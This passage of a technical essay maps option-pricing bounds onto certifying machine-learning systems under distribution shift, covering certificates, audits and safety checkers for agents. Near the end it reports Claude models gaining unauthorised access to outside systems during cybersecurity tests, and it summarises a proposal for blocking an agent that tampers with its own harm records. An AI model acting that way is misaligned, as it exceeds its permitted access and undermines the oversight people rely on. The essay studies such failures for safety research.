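If the uncertainty set places too few restrictions on which cases can occur, the worst distribution will put much of its weight on cases that nobody has observed. The certifier can temporarily remove those cases and recalculate the bound to see how much they widen it. In the stock example, removing all prices below 80 lowers the bound from 100 to 20, so the possibility of a collapse explains most of the width. If the bound barely changes, something else is making it wide. The final certificate can leave out the unobserved cases only if there is evidence against them.

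The certifier can check whether an instrument is useful by looking at its weight in the dual certificate. In the 11.6% certificate from earlier, the difficulty score had a weight of 0.24, so lowering the limit on its average by 0.1 would lower the bound by 2.4 percentage points. An instrument with no connection to the errors, such as average image brightness, might have a weight of zero, in which case measuring it slightly more precisely would not change the bound.

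High-dimensional data can make the sampling allowance very large, as in the earlier calculation for small photographs. A certifier can check for this by setting the shift allowance to zero. With 440 errors in 10,000 test inputs, the bound should then be about 4.8%. If it is 60%, the sampling allowance is too large, and using the classifier's scores instead of the images should lower the bound sharply.

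If the score has a maximum, the certifier can instead redraw the calibration sample many times and raise the margin in small steps. If the sets suddenly go from a few labels to all of them, the threshold has passed the maximum. An average set size can hide this jump if it excludes vacuous sets, which contain every label. On unshifted ImageNet photographs with a margin of 0.03, Long and colleagues found an average of 3.0 labels per set when they left out the 6% of samples with vacuous sets. Including those samples raised the average to 63.1.

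Rare but severe losses can account for most of a bound even if they never occur in testing, so it helps to calculate their contribution separately. Suppose an ordinary error causes a loss of 1, a severe error causes a loss of 10,000, and 10,000 tests produce 440 ordinary errors and no severe ones. At 95% confidence, the rate of severe errors could still be as high as about 0.03%. Severe errors then add about 3 to the bound on the expected loss, while ordinary errors add about 0.05. Reducing the severe part to 0.05 would take about 600,000 tests without a severe error.

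### Real ignorance and avoidable width

A bound may be wide because the evidence allows a bad outcome, because the uncertainty set contains unrealistic distributions, or because the calculation is loose. Long and colleagues show how much the calculation can matter by comparing three formulas for the number of calibration examples needed before a prediction set can exclude any answers at 95% confidence.

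| Largest acceptable miss rate | Exact calculation | Bernstein's inequality | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 172 | 170 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,712 | 15,178 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 17,119 | 1,499,866 |

For a miss rate of 1%, the sample must include at least one score from the highest 1% of the distribution. The chance that N examples include none is 0.99^N, which first falls below 5% at N = 299.

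An engineer who applies Hoeffding's inequality to 1,000 examples will get a vacuous set, although the exact calculation gives a usable threshold from the same data. With 200 examples, the exact calculation fails too, and no better formula would help, because the sample has a 13% chance of containing nothing from the highest 1%.

The shift allowance has a similar limit. Suppose the engineer has 1,000 examples and wants 90% coverage with 90% confidence. The formula for the higher-ranked score, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, becomes vacuous if more than about 6.5% of the data can change arbitrarily. Using the exact calculation in the same proof raises this limit to about 9.8%. Above 10%, the changed data alone could cause more misses than 90% coverage allows, so the bound is vacuous however the engineer calculates it.

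Once the calculation is exact, the certifier can judge the set by whether its worst distribution is believable. In the forward-start example, the worst case is a market with frequent moderate price changes. That is believable, so a seller who has only ordinary option prices does not know whether the option is worth 4 or 6. For the call with a superhedging price of 99, the worst case is a stock that becomes worthless 99% of the time. Few sellers would find this believable, so a better set would limit the volatility or the size of a crash.

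An exact calculation is usually infeasible for a large neural network, but an attack can help distinguish a loose calculation from a real problem. Suppose the largest acceptable error is 10% and the certified bound is 35%. If an attack finds a distribution in the set with an error rate of 12%, no tighter calculation can bring the bound down to 10%. The certifier then has to ask whether that distribution could occur. If the strongest attack reaches only 6%, the true worst case lies somewhere between 6% and 35%, and a better calculation might still show that the system is acceptable.

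## Narrowing the bound without giving up the guarantee

A certifier who knows why a bound is too wide can look to finance for three remedies. An option seller can hedge with more instruments, assume more about how prices behave, or promise less. Applying these remedies to learned systems is mostly an inference, but researchers have directly studied the third in systems that can decline to answer.

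### A second option and a second statistic

In the three-price example, the call with a strike of 100 can have any price between 0 and 10. Suppose a call with a strike of 90 also trades, and dealers buy it at 12 and sell it at 14. It pays 0, 10 or 30, so if p is the probability of a rise, its expected payout is

10 × (1 − 2p) + 30p = 10 + 10p.

This lies between 12 and 14 only if p is between 0.2 and 0.4. The strike-100 call is worth 20p, so its range shrinks to between 4 and 8.

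A seller who charges 8 can buy two strike-90 calls for 28 and short one share for 100, which leaves 80 in cash.

| Final stock price | Cash | Cost of buying back the share | Payout of two strike-90 calls | Total | Owed on the strike-100 call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 80 | 120 | 60 | 20 | 20 |

A buyer who pays 4 can make the opposite trades, selling the strike-90 calls at 12 each, and never lose money. The remaining gap of 4 comes from the dealers' spread of 2 on each of the two calls.

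For the three-group classifier, the 11.6% certificate used only a limit of 0.4 on the average difficulty score. Suppose the certifier also has evidence that at most 5% of deployment inputs come from group C. The new certificate is

error ≤ 0.02 + 0.18 × score + 0.12 × (1 if the input comes from C, otherwise 0).

The right side equals 2% in A, 20% in B and 50% in C, which are exactly the error rates. Averaging it gives a bound of

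0.02 + 0.18 × 0.4 + 0.12 × 0.05 = 9.8%.

No valid bound can be lower than 9.8%, because a mix of 65% A, 30% B and 5% C meets both limits and has that error rate. With the score alone, a weight of 0.18 was too low because it left the right side 12 percentage points short in C, but the new instrument fills that gap.

The option seller buys the strike-90 calls once, and the contract fixes their payoff, but the deployer has to keep sorting samples of inputs into groups because C's share can change at any time. With the earlier sampling limit of 6.3% on C's share, the bound rises to 9.96%. Each measured limit also adds a way for the certificate to fail, so if the limits on the score and on C's share each hold with 95% confidence, the certifier can be only 90% confident in the bound.

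### Instruments that track the loss

A new limit lowers the bound only if it rules out every worst-case distribution. The worst-case mix that gives the 11.6% bound has 20% of inputs from C, so limiting C's share to 25% would leave the bound at 11.6%.

Variance swaps show how well instruments can work when they track the payout closely. A variance swap pays according to the sum of a stock's squared log returns, which are the changes in the logarithm of its price. For a small move from S₀ to S₁,

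(log return)² ≈ 2 × (S₁ − S₀)/S₀ − 2 × ln(S₁/S₀).

For a rise from 100 to 110, the left side is 0.0091 and the right side is 0.0094. The first term on the right is the gain from keeping a fixed amount invested in the stock. Summed over many moves, the second term depends only on the initial and final prices, and a trader can reproduce it with ordinary options. The swap therefore has a single price if options trade at every strike and the stock price never jumps.

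Davis, Obłój and Raval (2010), in *Arbitrage bounds for prices of weighted variance swaps*, studied the more realistic case in which only a finite number of put options trade. Using data on S&P 500 index options, they found that quoted swap prices were surprisingly close to the lower bound. But the upper bound for an ordinary variance swap is infinite, because the swap's payout grows without limit as the stock price approaches zero, while a finite number of puts can pay only a limited amount. The puts therefore give a useful bound only to the buyer. A certifier would have the same problem as the seller with a statistic that tracks ordinary errors but not rare, severe ones.

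Sester (2023), in *On intermediate Marginals in Martingale Optimal Transportation*, measured how much extra option prices narrow the price bounds on a claim that pays the size of a stock's move between two dates. The extra options expire on a date in between. In a constructed example, adding their prices raised the lower bound by 12.4%, from 28.13 to 31.63, but left the upper bound at 39.99. Sester then used prices of Alphabet and Apple options from 11 October 2022, with ten combinations of dates for each stock. The lower bound rose by at most 3.44%. The upper bound fell in only two of the twenty cases, by at most 0.65%, so the extra options would hardly have helped a seller.

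Sester proves that the extra prices leave the bound unchanged exactly when at least one worst-case model is already consistent with them. For example, they cannot narrow the bound if the price distribution on the middle date is a weighted average of the distributions on the other two dates. Any model of the two outer dates can then reproduce the middle distribution if a coin toss decides whether the stock makes its whole move before or after the middle date.

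The date that the extra prices describe also matters. In another of Sester's examples, the claim pays the stock's rise, if any, between the first and last of six dates. Adding option prices for the fifth date first and working backward narrowed the range faster than starting from the second date. With all four intermediate dates included, the upper and lower bounds met. A certifier with a limited budget should likewise start with the statistic closest to the loss, such as the error rate in a small labelled sample from deployment.

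### Assumptions about behaviour

The 9.8% bound also assumes that the error rate within each group stays the same. Without this assumption, measuring the inputs would not help, so the assumption needs its own evidence, such as new labelled examples from every group.

Finance has a similar case. *Model-Free Price Bounds Under Dynamic Option Trading* (Neufeld and Sester, 2021) lets the seller trade options at later dates as well as at the start. It shows that this freedom alone does not lower the superhedging price, however many options are available, because nothing limits what the options will cost later. The price falls only if the seller can rule out some future option prices and every worst-case model violates the new limits.

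The forward-start option from the previous section is worth between 4 and 6. Suppose its seller knows that on the first date, an option with the required strike and expiry will cost at most 5. The seller can then keep 5 in cash and buy that option on that date, so the superhedging price falls from 6 to 5. If the option instead costs 5.50, the seller is 0.50 short. A deployer who plans to pass difficult inputs to people can lower the bound in the same way, but only with a limit on how often those people will be wrong and evidence that enough of them will be available.

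In one test, Neufeld and Sester assumed that future option prices would imply a volatility within some distance of 30%. With price distributions taken from Apple options, the upper bounds fell as they narrowed this range and as they made more options tradable. They also found that call options on S&P 500 companies on 10 June 2020 were generally quoted far below the stock price, which is their theoretical maximum. This supports assuming a lower maximum in ordinary conditions, but prices from a single day cannot show that it will hold in a crisis.

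Two other assumptions are the Markov property, under which the future depends only on the present state, and homogeneity, under which prices follow the same rule in every period. Sester describes an earlier example with nine dates and a claim on the final move. Adding the price distributions for the first seven dates did not change the bounds, but adding homogeneity as well narrowed them a lot. Earlier prices are informative about the last move only if the stock follows the same rule throughout.

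Suppose that 10% of a deployed system's days are bad and that 30% of bad days are followed by another bad day. The chance of two bad days in a row is then 3%. Without further assumptions, the chance of three in a row could also be 3%, because every pair might belong to a longer run. Under the Markov property, it is 10% × 30% × 30% = 0.9%. But a broken camera that goes unnoticed for a week would violate the assumption and cause the kind of long run that the certifier wants to exclude. The certifier can test the assumption by checking whether bad days are more common after two bad days than after one.

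### Good deals and abandoned cases

In 2000, John Cochrane and Jesús Saá-Requejo introduced good-deal bounds, which exclude prices that would make a trade implausibly attractive, even if the trade carries some risk. They measure attractiveness by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average profit above the interest rate divided by its standard deviation.

Suppose the stock in the three-price example falls, stays at 100 or rises with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the highest plausible Sharpe ratio is 0.5. A seller who charges 7.5 and holds half a share gains 7.5 if the stock stays at 100 and loses 2.5 otherwise. The average profit is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 5, so the ratio is 0.5. The same calculation for a buyer gives a lower limit of 2.5. The price range shrinks from 0–10 to 2.5–7.5, but a seller who charges 7.5 still loses money half the time.

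In this example, the rule keeps only the martingale measures within a chi-square ball of radius 0.5² = 0.25 around the assumed probabilities. A certifier could draw the same ball around the source distribution, which would limit the classifier's error to about 14.7%. But the financial justification doesn't carry over. Traders take unusually good deals, and their trades push the price back. Nothing similar pushes deployment data back towards the test data, so the certifier needs separate evidence for the radius.

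Hans Föllmer and Peter Leukert proposed quantile hedging in 1999, which covers the claim with a chosen probability instead of in every case. If the stock can also reach 60 or 140, the strike-100 call costs 20 to superhedge. Suppose each of these two prices has probability 0.1%. A seller who leaves the rise to 140 uncovered can start with only 13.33 and hold a third of a share, and this hedge covers the call with probability 99.9%. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, the seller owes 40 and has 26.67.

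Föllmer and Leukert use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, to choose which cases to abandon, favouring those that are expensive to cover but unlikely to happen. The method requires probabilities that the seller trusts. If the chance of a rise to 140 could be as high as 5%, the seller can promise success only 95% of the time. A certifier who leaves out rare inputs must likewise put an upper bound on how often they occur under every distribution in the uncertainty set, and should state how much harm they could do.

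### Declining to answer

Suppose the three-group classifier passes every input from C to a person. If the average difficulty score of all inputs is still at most 0.4, at most 40% of the inputs it answers come from B. Its error rate on those answers is then at most

0.02 + 0.18 × 0.4 = 9.2%.

The person may have to handle up to 20% of inputs.

A guarantee about the answers also needs a minimum answer rate, which *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) calls a floor. The certifier must certify both the error limit and the floor, or issue no certificate. The paper assumes a covariate shift with a known cap on the likelihood ratio, and the available data are labelled source examples and unlabelled deployment inputs.

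Some floors cannot be supported by any amount of data. Suppose 50% of deployment inputs come from A, 30% from B and 20% from C, and at most 10% of answers may be wrong. Out of every 100 inputs, the system can answer all 80 from A and B with 7 errors. It can then answer another 2.5 from C and get half of them wrong, for a total of 8.25 errors in 82.5 answers. This reaches the 10% limit, so the floor for these groups cannot be above 82.5%.

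Just below the highest possible answer rate, certification is possible but expensive. Up to constants and logarithms, Liu and colleagues find that it takes

- floor / (κ × gap)² labelled source examples, and
- floor / gap² unlabelled deployment inputs,

where the gap is the distance between the floor and the highest possible answer rate. The number κ measures how far the error rate on the last inputs added exceeds the error limit. Halving the gap therefore quadruples both requirements. In simulations designed to match the theory, the number of labelled examples grew in proportion to the gap to the power −2.002. In two other families of simulations, the exponents were about −1.6 and −1.8.

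### What the simulations certified

To test a system on deployment data, the certifier can weight each source example by the likelihood ratio of its input. Liu and colleagues compared methods that are given these weights with methods that estimate them. They ran at least 1,000 simulations for each of 1,024 combinations of settings.

| Method | Cells with at least one certificate | Cells in which the method failed a test of its guarantee |
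|---|---|---|
| Known weights | 583 | 0 |
| Estimated weights | 8 | 0 |
| Distributionally robust baseline | 0 | 0 |
| No guarantee on the floor | 112 | 108 |
| Estimates treated as exact | 1,024 | 662 |

The methods with known and estimated weights issued no false certificates in any simulation. The robust baseline also issued none, but only because it never certified anything. Liu and colleagues do not count this as evidence that it works.

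The method with estimated weights divides the inputs into groups before seeing the data and assumes that the weight is constant within each group. In one setting, it needed about a million examples to certify every time, 64 times as many as the method with known weights. The two methods also differ in other ways, so estimating the weights may explain only part of this gap. With about a million examples, the method with estimated weights certified every time with 4 groups, 72% of the time with 8, and never with 16 or more.

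They also tried the method on a real shift. The labelled data were questions from SQuAD, which is based on Wikipedia, and the deployment data were questions about news articles from NewsQA. The system had to answer at least 60% of questions, with at most 10% of its answers wrong. The method did not certify the system in any of the 1,000 runs with the language model Llama-3-8B or the 1,000 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

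The refusals alone could mean either that the promise was impossible to keep or that there was too little data, but a separate analysis using the correct answers suggests that it was impossible. At a 10% error rate, Llama could answer an estimated 5% of questions and DeepSeek 20.9%. Even at a 20% error rate, DeepSeek could answer only 52.5%. The operator would therefore have needed a better model or a weaker promise rather than more calibration data. The method that treated its estimates as exact reported success in 99.9% of runs with Llama, although 27.8% of the answers were wrong.

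### Why unknown weights defeat every method

Liu and colleagues prove that if a certifier knows only the cap on the weights, no method works for every covariate shift within that cap. For any sample size, some system meets the promise by a comfortable margin, but every valid method fails to certify it at least half the time. Their proof sets both the error limit and the floor at 50% and uses a cap of at least 2.

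The idea is easier to see in a simplified version. Suppose the inputs consist of many pairs of types. In each pair, the system has an error rate of 40% on one type and 60% on the other. In deployment, one type in each pair becomes 1.5 times as common and the other half as common. If the easier type always grows, the error rate is

(1.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 60%) / 2 = 45%.

If the harder type always grows, the error rate is 55%.

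The labelled source examples show which type is harder, and the unlabelled deployment inputs show which type has grown. The certifier needs both kinds of data from the same pair to connect these facts. However large the samples are, the inputs might be divided into so many pairs that the certifier almost never gets both kinds from the same one. The data then look nearly the same whether the true error rate is 45% or 55%, so a method that usually certifies a system with a 45% error rate would often wrongly certify one with 55%. Because of the floor, the system can't avoid this problem by declining to answer most of these inputs.

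If the certifier knows the weights, it no longer needs the deployment data to determine which types have become more common. Using a fixed, limited number of groups also works, because each group eventually collects enough data of both kinds. But the guarantee then requires constant weights within each group. When Liu and colleagues simulated shifts that broke this assumption, the method issued false certificates and could not detect the problem.

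### Evidence for a lower bound

Suppose the largest acceptable error is 10% and the first bound is 11.6%. Several changes would bring the bound below the limit:

| Change | New bound | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit C to 5% of inputs | 9.8% | Group counts from deployment |
| Lower the limit on the average score from 0.4 to 0.33 | 9.9% | Scores of deployment inputs |
| Lower C's assumed error rate from 50% to 40% | 9.6% | New labelled examples from C |
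| Pass inputs from C to a person | 9.2% of the system's own answers | Proof that the system recognises inputs from C, and staff for up to 20% of inputs |

A certifier could solve 0.02 + 0.24 × limit = 0.10, find that the limit on the score must be about 0.33, and then look for a reason to adopt it. An exact check of the certificate would not reveal this, because the calculations are correct whether or not there is evidence for the limit. As with removing distributions from the set, the evidence should be just as convincing if it had raised the limit to 0.45 and the bound to 12.8%.

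Lowering the promise after seeing the results also doesn't narrow the bound. Liu and colleagues chose the 60% floor for the question-answering test before examining the data. Reducing it to 20% because DeepSeek could answer about that many questions would change the promise, and the operator would have to decide whether a system held to that lower floor is still useful.

Even real measurements can mislead a certifier who searches through many of them. Suppose the certifier measures 20 deployment statistics, sets a 95% upper limit on each, and keeps the one that lowers the bound most. If the sampling errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one limit is too low, and the certifier is more likely to choose such a limit. To be 95% confident in all 20, the certifier can use a 99.75% limit for each. With 50 inputs from C in a sample of 1,000, the limit on C's share then rises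 from 6.3% to about 7.2%. The bound rises from 9.96% to about 10.1%, so the certifier needs a larger sample before approving the system.

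## Testing a certificate on real shifts and on general-purpose agents

A certificate can be calculated correctly and still fail in use. The first certificate for the three-group classifier, for example, limits the expected error to 11.6% if the average difficulty score is at most 0.4 and the error rates within the groups stay at 2%, 20% and 50%. If the classifier later does worse than 11.6%, an auditor has to find out whether the calculation or the assumptions were wrong.

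### Wrong proofs and wrong sets

If the proof contains an error, some distribution inside the uncertainty set may have an expected loss above the bound. If the set is wrong because it excludes the deployment distribution, the certificate is still true but does not apply to that deployment.

| Certified bound | Deployment mix | Average score | Actual error | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2%, from the invalid weights | 80% A, 20% C | 0.4 | 11.6% | Error in the proof |
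| 11.6% | 70% A, 30% C | 0.6 | 16.4% | Limit on the score too low |
| 11.6% | 80% A, 20% C, with A's error rate at 8% | 0.4 | 16.4% | Error rates within the groups changed |

Each failure needs a different repair. Correct weights fix the first certificate. The second needs a limit of 0.6 on the score, which raises the bound to 16.4%. In the third row the score has not changed, so only new labelled examples can reveal the problem.

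A small sample can also look bad by chance. A classifier with a true error rate of 11.6% makes 16 or more errors in 100 answers about one time in nine.

### What the auditor does

No single source describes a complete audit of this kind. The procedure below is an inference from the two theories, although researchers have carried out parts of it.

Before deployment, the certifier gives the auditor a dated copy of the loss, the uncertainty set, the evidence for each limit, and the calculation. Otherwise, a certifier who sees an average score of 0.55 in deployment could say that the limit had always been 0.6.

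The auditor then replays past shifts, applying the certifier's method to the data available before each one and checking whether the resulting set contained what came next and whether the bound held. In Zhang and Yang's replay, the hedges fell short only when returns left the fitted range, which suggests the failures came from the choice of set rather than an error in the proof.

A replay tests the certificate only if the certifier did not use that shift to build the set. If the certifier sets the radius to the distance of the farthest of 19 hospitals, all 19 will lie inside the set by construction. With fresh shifts, the auditor can count how often the deployment distribution falls outside the set. If the set contains that distribution 95% of the time, as it should, the chance of five or more misses in 20 independent replays is only 0.3%.

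Next, the auditor searches inside the set for a distribution that breaks the bound, such as the mix in the first row of the table. For a neural network, a failed search is only weak evidence that the bound holds, so the auditor also has to check the certificate itself.

The auditor also looks for plausible distributions outside the set, starting with small changes. Suppose the largest acceptable error is 12%. If the mix is already at its worst, a rise of half a percentage point in A's error rate would bring the error to that limit. A slightly worn camera lens might cause that rise, so the certifier should either include the change in the set or explain why it cannot happen.

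Finally, the certificate should list the events that end it. For this classifier, they would include an average score above 0.4, a higher error rate in a labelled sample from any group, a new camera, a new version of the software and the passing of an expiry date. Someone must be responsible for monitoring each of these. Because labels arrive late, the deployer may notice a lapse only after many errors.

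### A hedger trained on worst cases

An audit shows whether a guarantee held. Preparing for a worst case could also make a system perform better, and He and colleagues tested this on deep hedging. In deep hedging, a neural network decides how much of each asset to hold on each date, and engineers train it on simulated price paths to reduce the losses left after hedging.

They first attacked conventionally trained networks by shifting paths simulated from the Heston model of random volatility within a Wasserstein ball. The loss was the average over a fixed share of the worst outcomes. At a radius of 0.05, the attack raised this loss by 11%, from 1.93 to 2.15, while the paths' autocorrelations (how closely prices on nearby dates move together) changed by less than 0.005. Checking a few summary statistics would probably not have revealed the shift.

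They then trained networks on attacked paths, updating the attack as the network changed. The baseline networks had the same design and were trained for the same number of passes through the data, but without attacks. Adversarial training took about ten times as much computing. The next table gives losses on a million new paths from the same Heston model. The highest loss is from the worst of the networks, each trained on a separate sample of the same size.

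| Training paths | Average loss, conventional | Average loss, adversarial | Highest loss, conventional | Highest loss, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.21 | 2.86 | 10.62 | 3.60 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 2.55 | 3.18 | 2.61 |
| 20,000 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 2.23 | 2.13 |
| 100,000 | 1.950 | 1.947 | One network only | One network only |

The headline figure in the University of St.Gallen's *New AI method for hedging finance market transactions* (2026) is the 54% reduction in the first row. The reduction is 0.2% with 100,000 paths. In the simpler Black–Scholes model, it is about 0.1% even with 5,000 paths.

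The test paths here come from the same distribution as the training paths, so the gain is protection against a small sample rather than against a shift. The best attack radius fell from 0.5 with 5,000 paths to 0.005 with 100,000, as expected if it compensates for sampling error, which shrinks with more data.

To create a shift, He and colleagues changed the parameters of the Heston model by up to 10% in either direction, in 100 random combinations. The results closely followed the same pattern, which suggests adversarial training again helped most when data were scarce.

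None of these networks comes with a certificate, because the attack searches only part of the Wasserstein ball.

### The same hedger in a real crisis

Markets supplied a natural shift in March 2020, when the pandemic caused a crash. He and colleagues fitted a price model to the 250 trading days before 8 March 2020 and trained hedgers on paths from it. They trained a second group on a wider range of parameters, taken from the extremes of 26 estimates going back to September 2008. They then tested both groups on 30-day stretches of real prices between March 2020 and September 2021. Lower losses are better:

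| Training | Apple | Amazon | Berkshire Hathaway | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent parameters, conventional | 0.292 | 0.297 | 0.199 | 0.261 | 0.327 |
| Recent parameters, adversarial | 0.252 | 0.241 | 0.169 | 0.240 | 0.189 |
| Historical range, conventional | 0.305 | 0.301 | 0.241 | 0.380 | 0.269 |
| Historical range, adversarial | 0.308 | 0.315 | 0.244 | 0.397 | 0.278 |

With recent parameters, adversarial training cut the loss for all five companies, by 8% to 42%. This is better evidence than the simulations because nobody designed the shift. But the 300 stretches overlap heavily, and only about 13 non-overlapping ones would fit in the period. The companies also all went through the same crisis.

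Conventional training on the historical range did worse than training on recent parameters for four of the five companies, and adding attacks raised the loss for all five. He et al. suggest that the old estimates no longer described the market. An uncertainty set that is too wide only raises the bound for a finished system, but it can also worsen the decisions of a system trained against it.

An earlier test in the same paper used a single price path per company, starting on 9 March 2020. In that test, conventional training on the historical range beat conventional training on recent parameters for all five companies. An auditor with only that test would have recommended the wider historical range.

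### Uncertainty sets that barely grow

An engineer can also have the system produce a new uncertainty set for each input, such as a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over the possible answers. The set should be large when the system has little evidence. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) tested whether credal sets grow under a shift. They trained classifiers on images of blood cells, then applied 11 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. With existing methods, accuracy fell sharply as the corruption got worse, but the sets grew only slightly.

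Most of these methods train several networks on the same data and base the size of the set on how much the networks disagree, but networks with the same training can agree and all be wrong.

The new method instead compares each input with the training examples. It gives every example a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how similar the network's internal representations of the two images are, and adds up the weights to measure the evidence. If all the evidence favours one class, the lowest probability that the credal set allows for that class is

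0.95^(1/evidence)

at the setting used in most of the tests.

| Evidence | Lowest probability of the favoured class |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.5% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.6% |

These sets grew as accuracy fell. The new method differed most from the others on images of an entirely different kind. Löhr and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it gives a random unfamiliar image a higher uncertainty than a random blood cell, so guessing would score 0.5. For breast scans, the six existing methods scored between 0.001 and 0.095, meaning that they almost always gave the scan a lower uncertainty than the cell. The new method scored 0.983. On everyday photographs, it scored 0.931, only slightly above the best of the others at 0.918.

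Larger credal sets are useful only if they lead to better decisions. In a simulated emergency department, some patients had sepsis with unusual symptoms, and the training data contained only about six such cases. Sending a septic patient home carried a loss of 20, while unnecessary caution carried a loss of 6 to 8. Choosing the action with the lowest worst-case tail loss over the new credal sets reduced the average loss in the worst outcomes from 10.2 to 6.7, but raised the overall average from 1.63 to 1.97. When applied to a single estimated distribution, or to the sets from one of the older methods, the same rule sent nearly everyone to intensive care, which roughly tripled the average loss. With 30 unusual cases in the training data, most of the new method's advantage disappeared.

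Löhr and colleagues leave open whether their sets can have a formal guarantee. The method also relies on the network's internal representation, so if the network represents an unfamiliar image much as it represents a familiar one, the set stays small. Most of the shifts they studied were artificial corruptions, like those in the ImageNet-C tests described earlier.

On the natural shifts described earlier, Liu and colleagues certified neither language model, and Poudel's forecast-based penalty barely predicted the change in error.

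### From classifiers to agents

All these systems have a fixed task and a calculable loss. A general-purpose agent, such as a language model that can browse the web, run programs and send email, has neither. If it deletes a file, the loss depends on whether anyone needed the file. Nobody can list all the situations it might meet, so a certifier cannot calculate the largest loss across them. The agent also changes its own inputs, since the emails it sends affect the replies it later reads.

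Even a test environment may differ from what its designers assume. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic also faulted the models' behaviour, but believes the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments.

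In audit terms, this was a wrong set. Even a flawless proof that an isolated agent cannot harm outsiders would not apply to these tests, because the agents were not isolated. An auditor could have caught the problem by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment. Other gaps are harder to find. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. It says that building evaluations that represent deployment is an open research problem.

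### Guarantees over a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that tests alone cannot give strong enough assurance for advanced systems. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. For example, human drivers might become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them.

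They propose three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does not. In option-pricing terms, the world model supplies the uncertainty set, the specification supplies the loss, and the verifier produces the certificate. This mapping is an inference.

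The closest match to superhedging is their treatment of people. An accurate model of a person would be too complicated to inspect, so the world model can instead define a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to check that the specification holds for every one. For the self-driving car, the set could include other drivers cutting in aggressively, even if none did so in testing.

Critics may object that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each of n steps, and the system is safe whenever the model is right, it stays safe with probability at least

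(1 − ε)^n.

For an agent that takes 1,000 steps, a per-step ε of 0.1% guarantees only a 37% chance of safety. Raising that to 99% requires an ε of about 0.001%. The formula is sound, but for long tasks it requires a very accurate model.

They also argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This reply is weaker, because people may not be able to inspect a model inside an AI system. Finally, they reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model these are at least written down. The cybersecurity tests support this point, since an auditor can check a written assumption that the network is isolated.

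The specification may be harder to supply than the world model. A drone's specification can be a region that the drone must not leave. A specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice would need to define harm and predict what each user will do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using easier substitutes for such concepts, or several specifications at once, but proving that a system meets a substitute does not guarantee that it meets the original specification.

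### Bounding harm across theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose checking each action just before the agent takes it. As data arrive, the checker updates the probabilities of many theories of how the world works. It blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too high a chance of harm.

Suppose three theories remain:

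| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 1% |
| Second | 25% | 2% |
| Third | 5% | 40% |

The average chance of harm is 3.2%. The proposed rule keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. With α at 0.1, the rule drops the third theory and gives a bound of 2%, which is below the average. With α at 0.04, it keeps that theory and the bound rises to 40%.

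If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule always keeps the true theory. The bound is then at least as high as the true chance of harm at every step.

The proof resembles the betting argument for monitoring. If p is the current probability of the true theory, 1/p never rises on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare 1/p to a stock that nobody can profit from holding. The data distribution can change over time, because each theory describes the whole sequence, including any shifts.

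In the experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions to earn rewards, but any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee would require α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the checker blocked almost every action, and the agent rarely exploded but earned little. Middling values of α gave results similar to using the average chance of harm, but the theorem provides no guarantee for any α above 1/1,024.

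Overcaution is the main practical objection, and Bengio and colleagues list it first among their open problems. A simple theory may fit all the data and still predict that a harmless action is dangerous. They suggest letting the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour.

The theorem also requires the true theory to be on the list from the start, which is unrealistic for an agent in the open world. If the true theory is missing, the probabilities will still concentrate on the theories closest to it, provided the data are independent and come from one distribution. But a theory can predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about a rare disaster. Bengio and colleagues hope that later versions will need only partial theories.

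Their framework offers one way to deal with an agent that interferes with its own monitoring. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records harm. No data can distinguish the two while the records are accurate, but after the agent tampers with the records, the data favour the wrong theory. If α is small enough, the checker keeps both theories until then, so it can block the first attempt at tampering, provided that tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

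### Theories that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, does not require a complete true theory. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent picks the action with the best worst-case expected result over the set. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Kosoy's work among the ways to model people whose behaviour nobody can predict precisely.

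Suppose an agent that handles requests gains 1 by acting on a genuine request and loses 5 by acting on a fraudulent one. Asking a person first gains 0.6 either way. If the agent's hypothesis is only that at least 90% of requests are genuine, the worst-case expected gain from acting is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4,

so the agent asks. If at least 99% are genuine, the figure is 0.94 and the agent acts. The hypothesis does not have to describe who sends the fraudulent requests or why.

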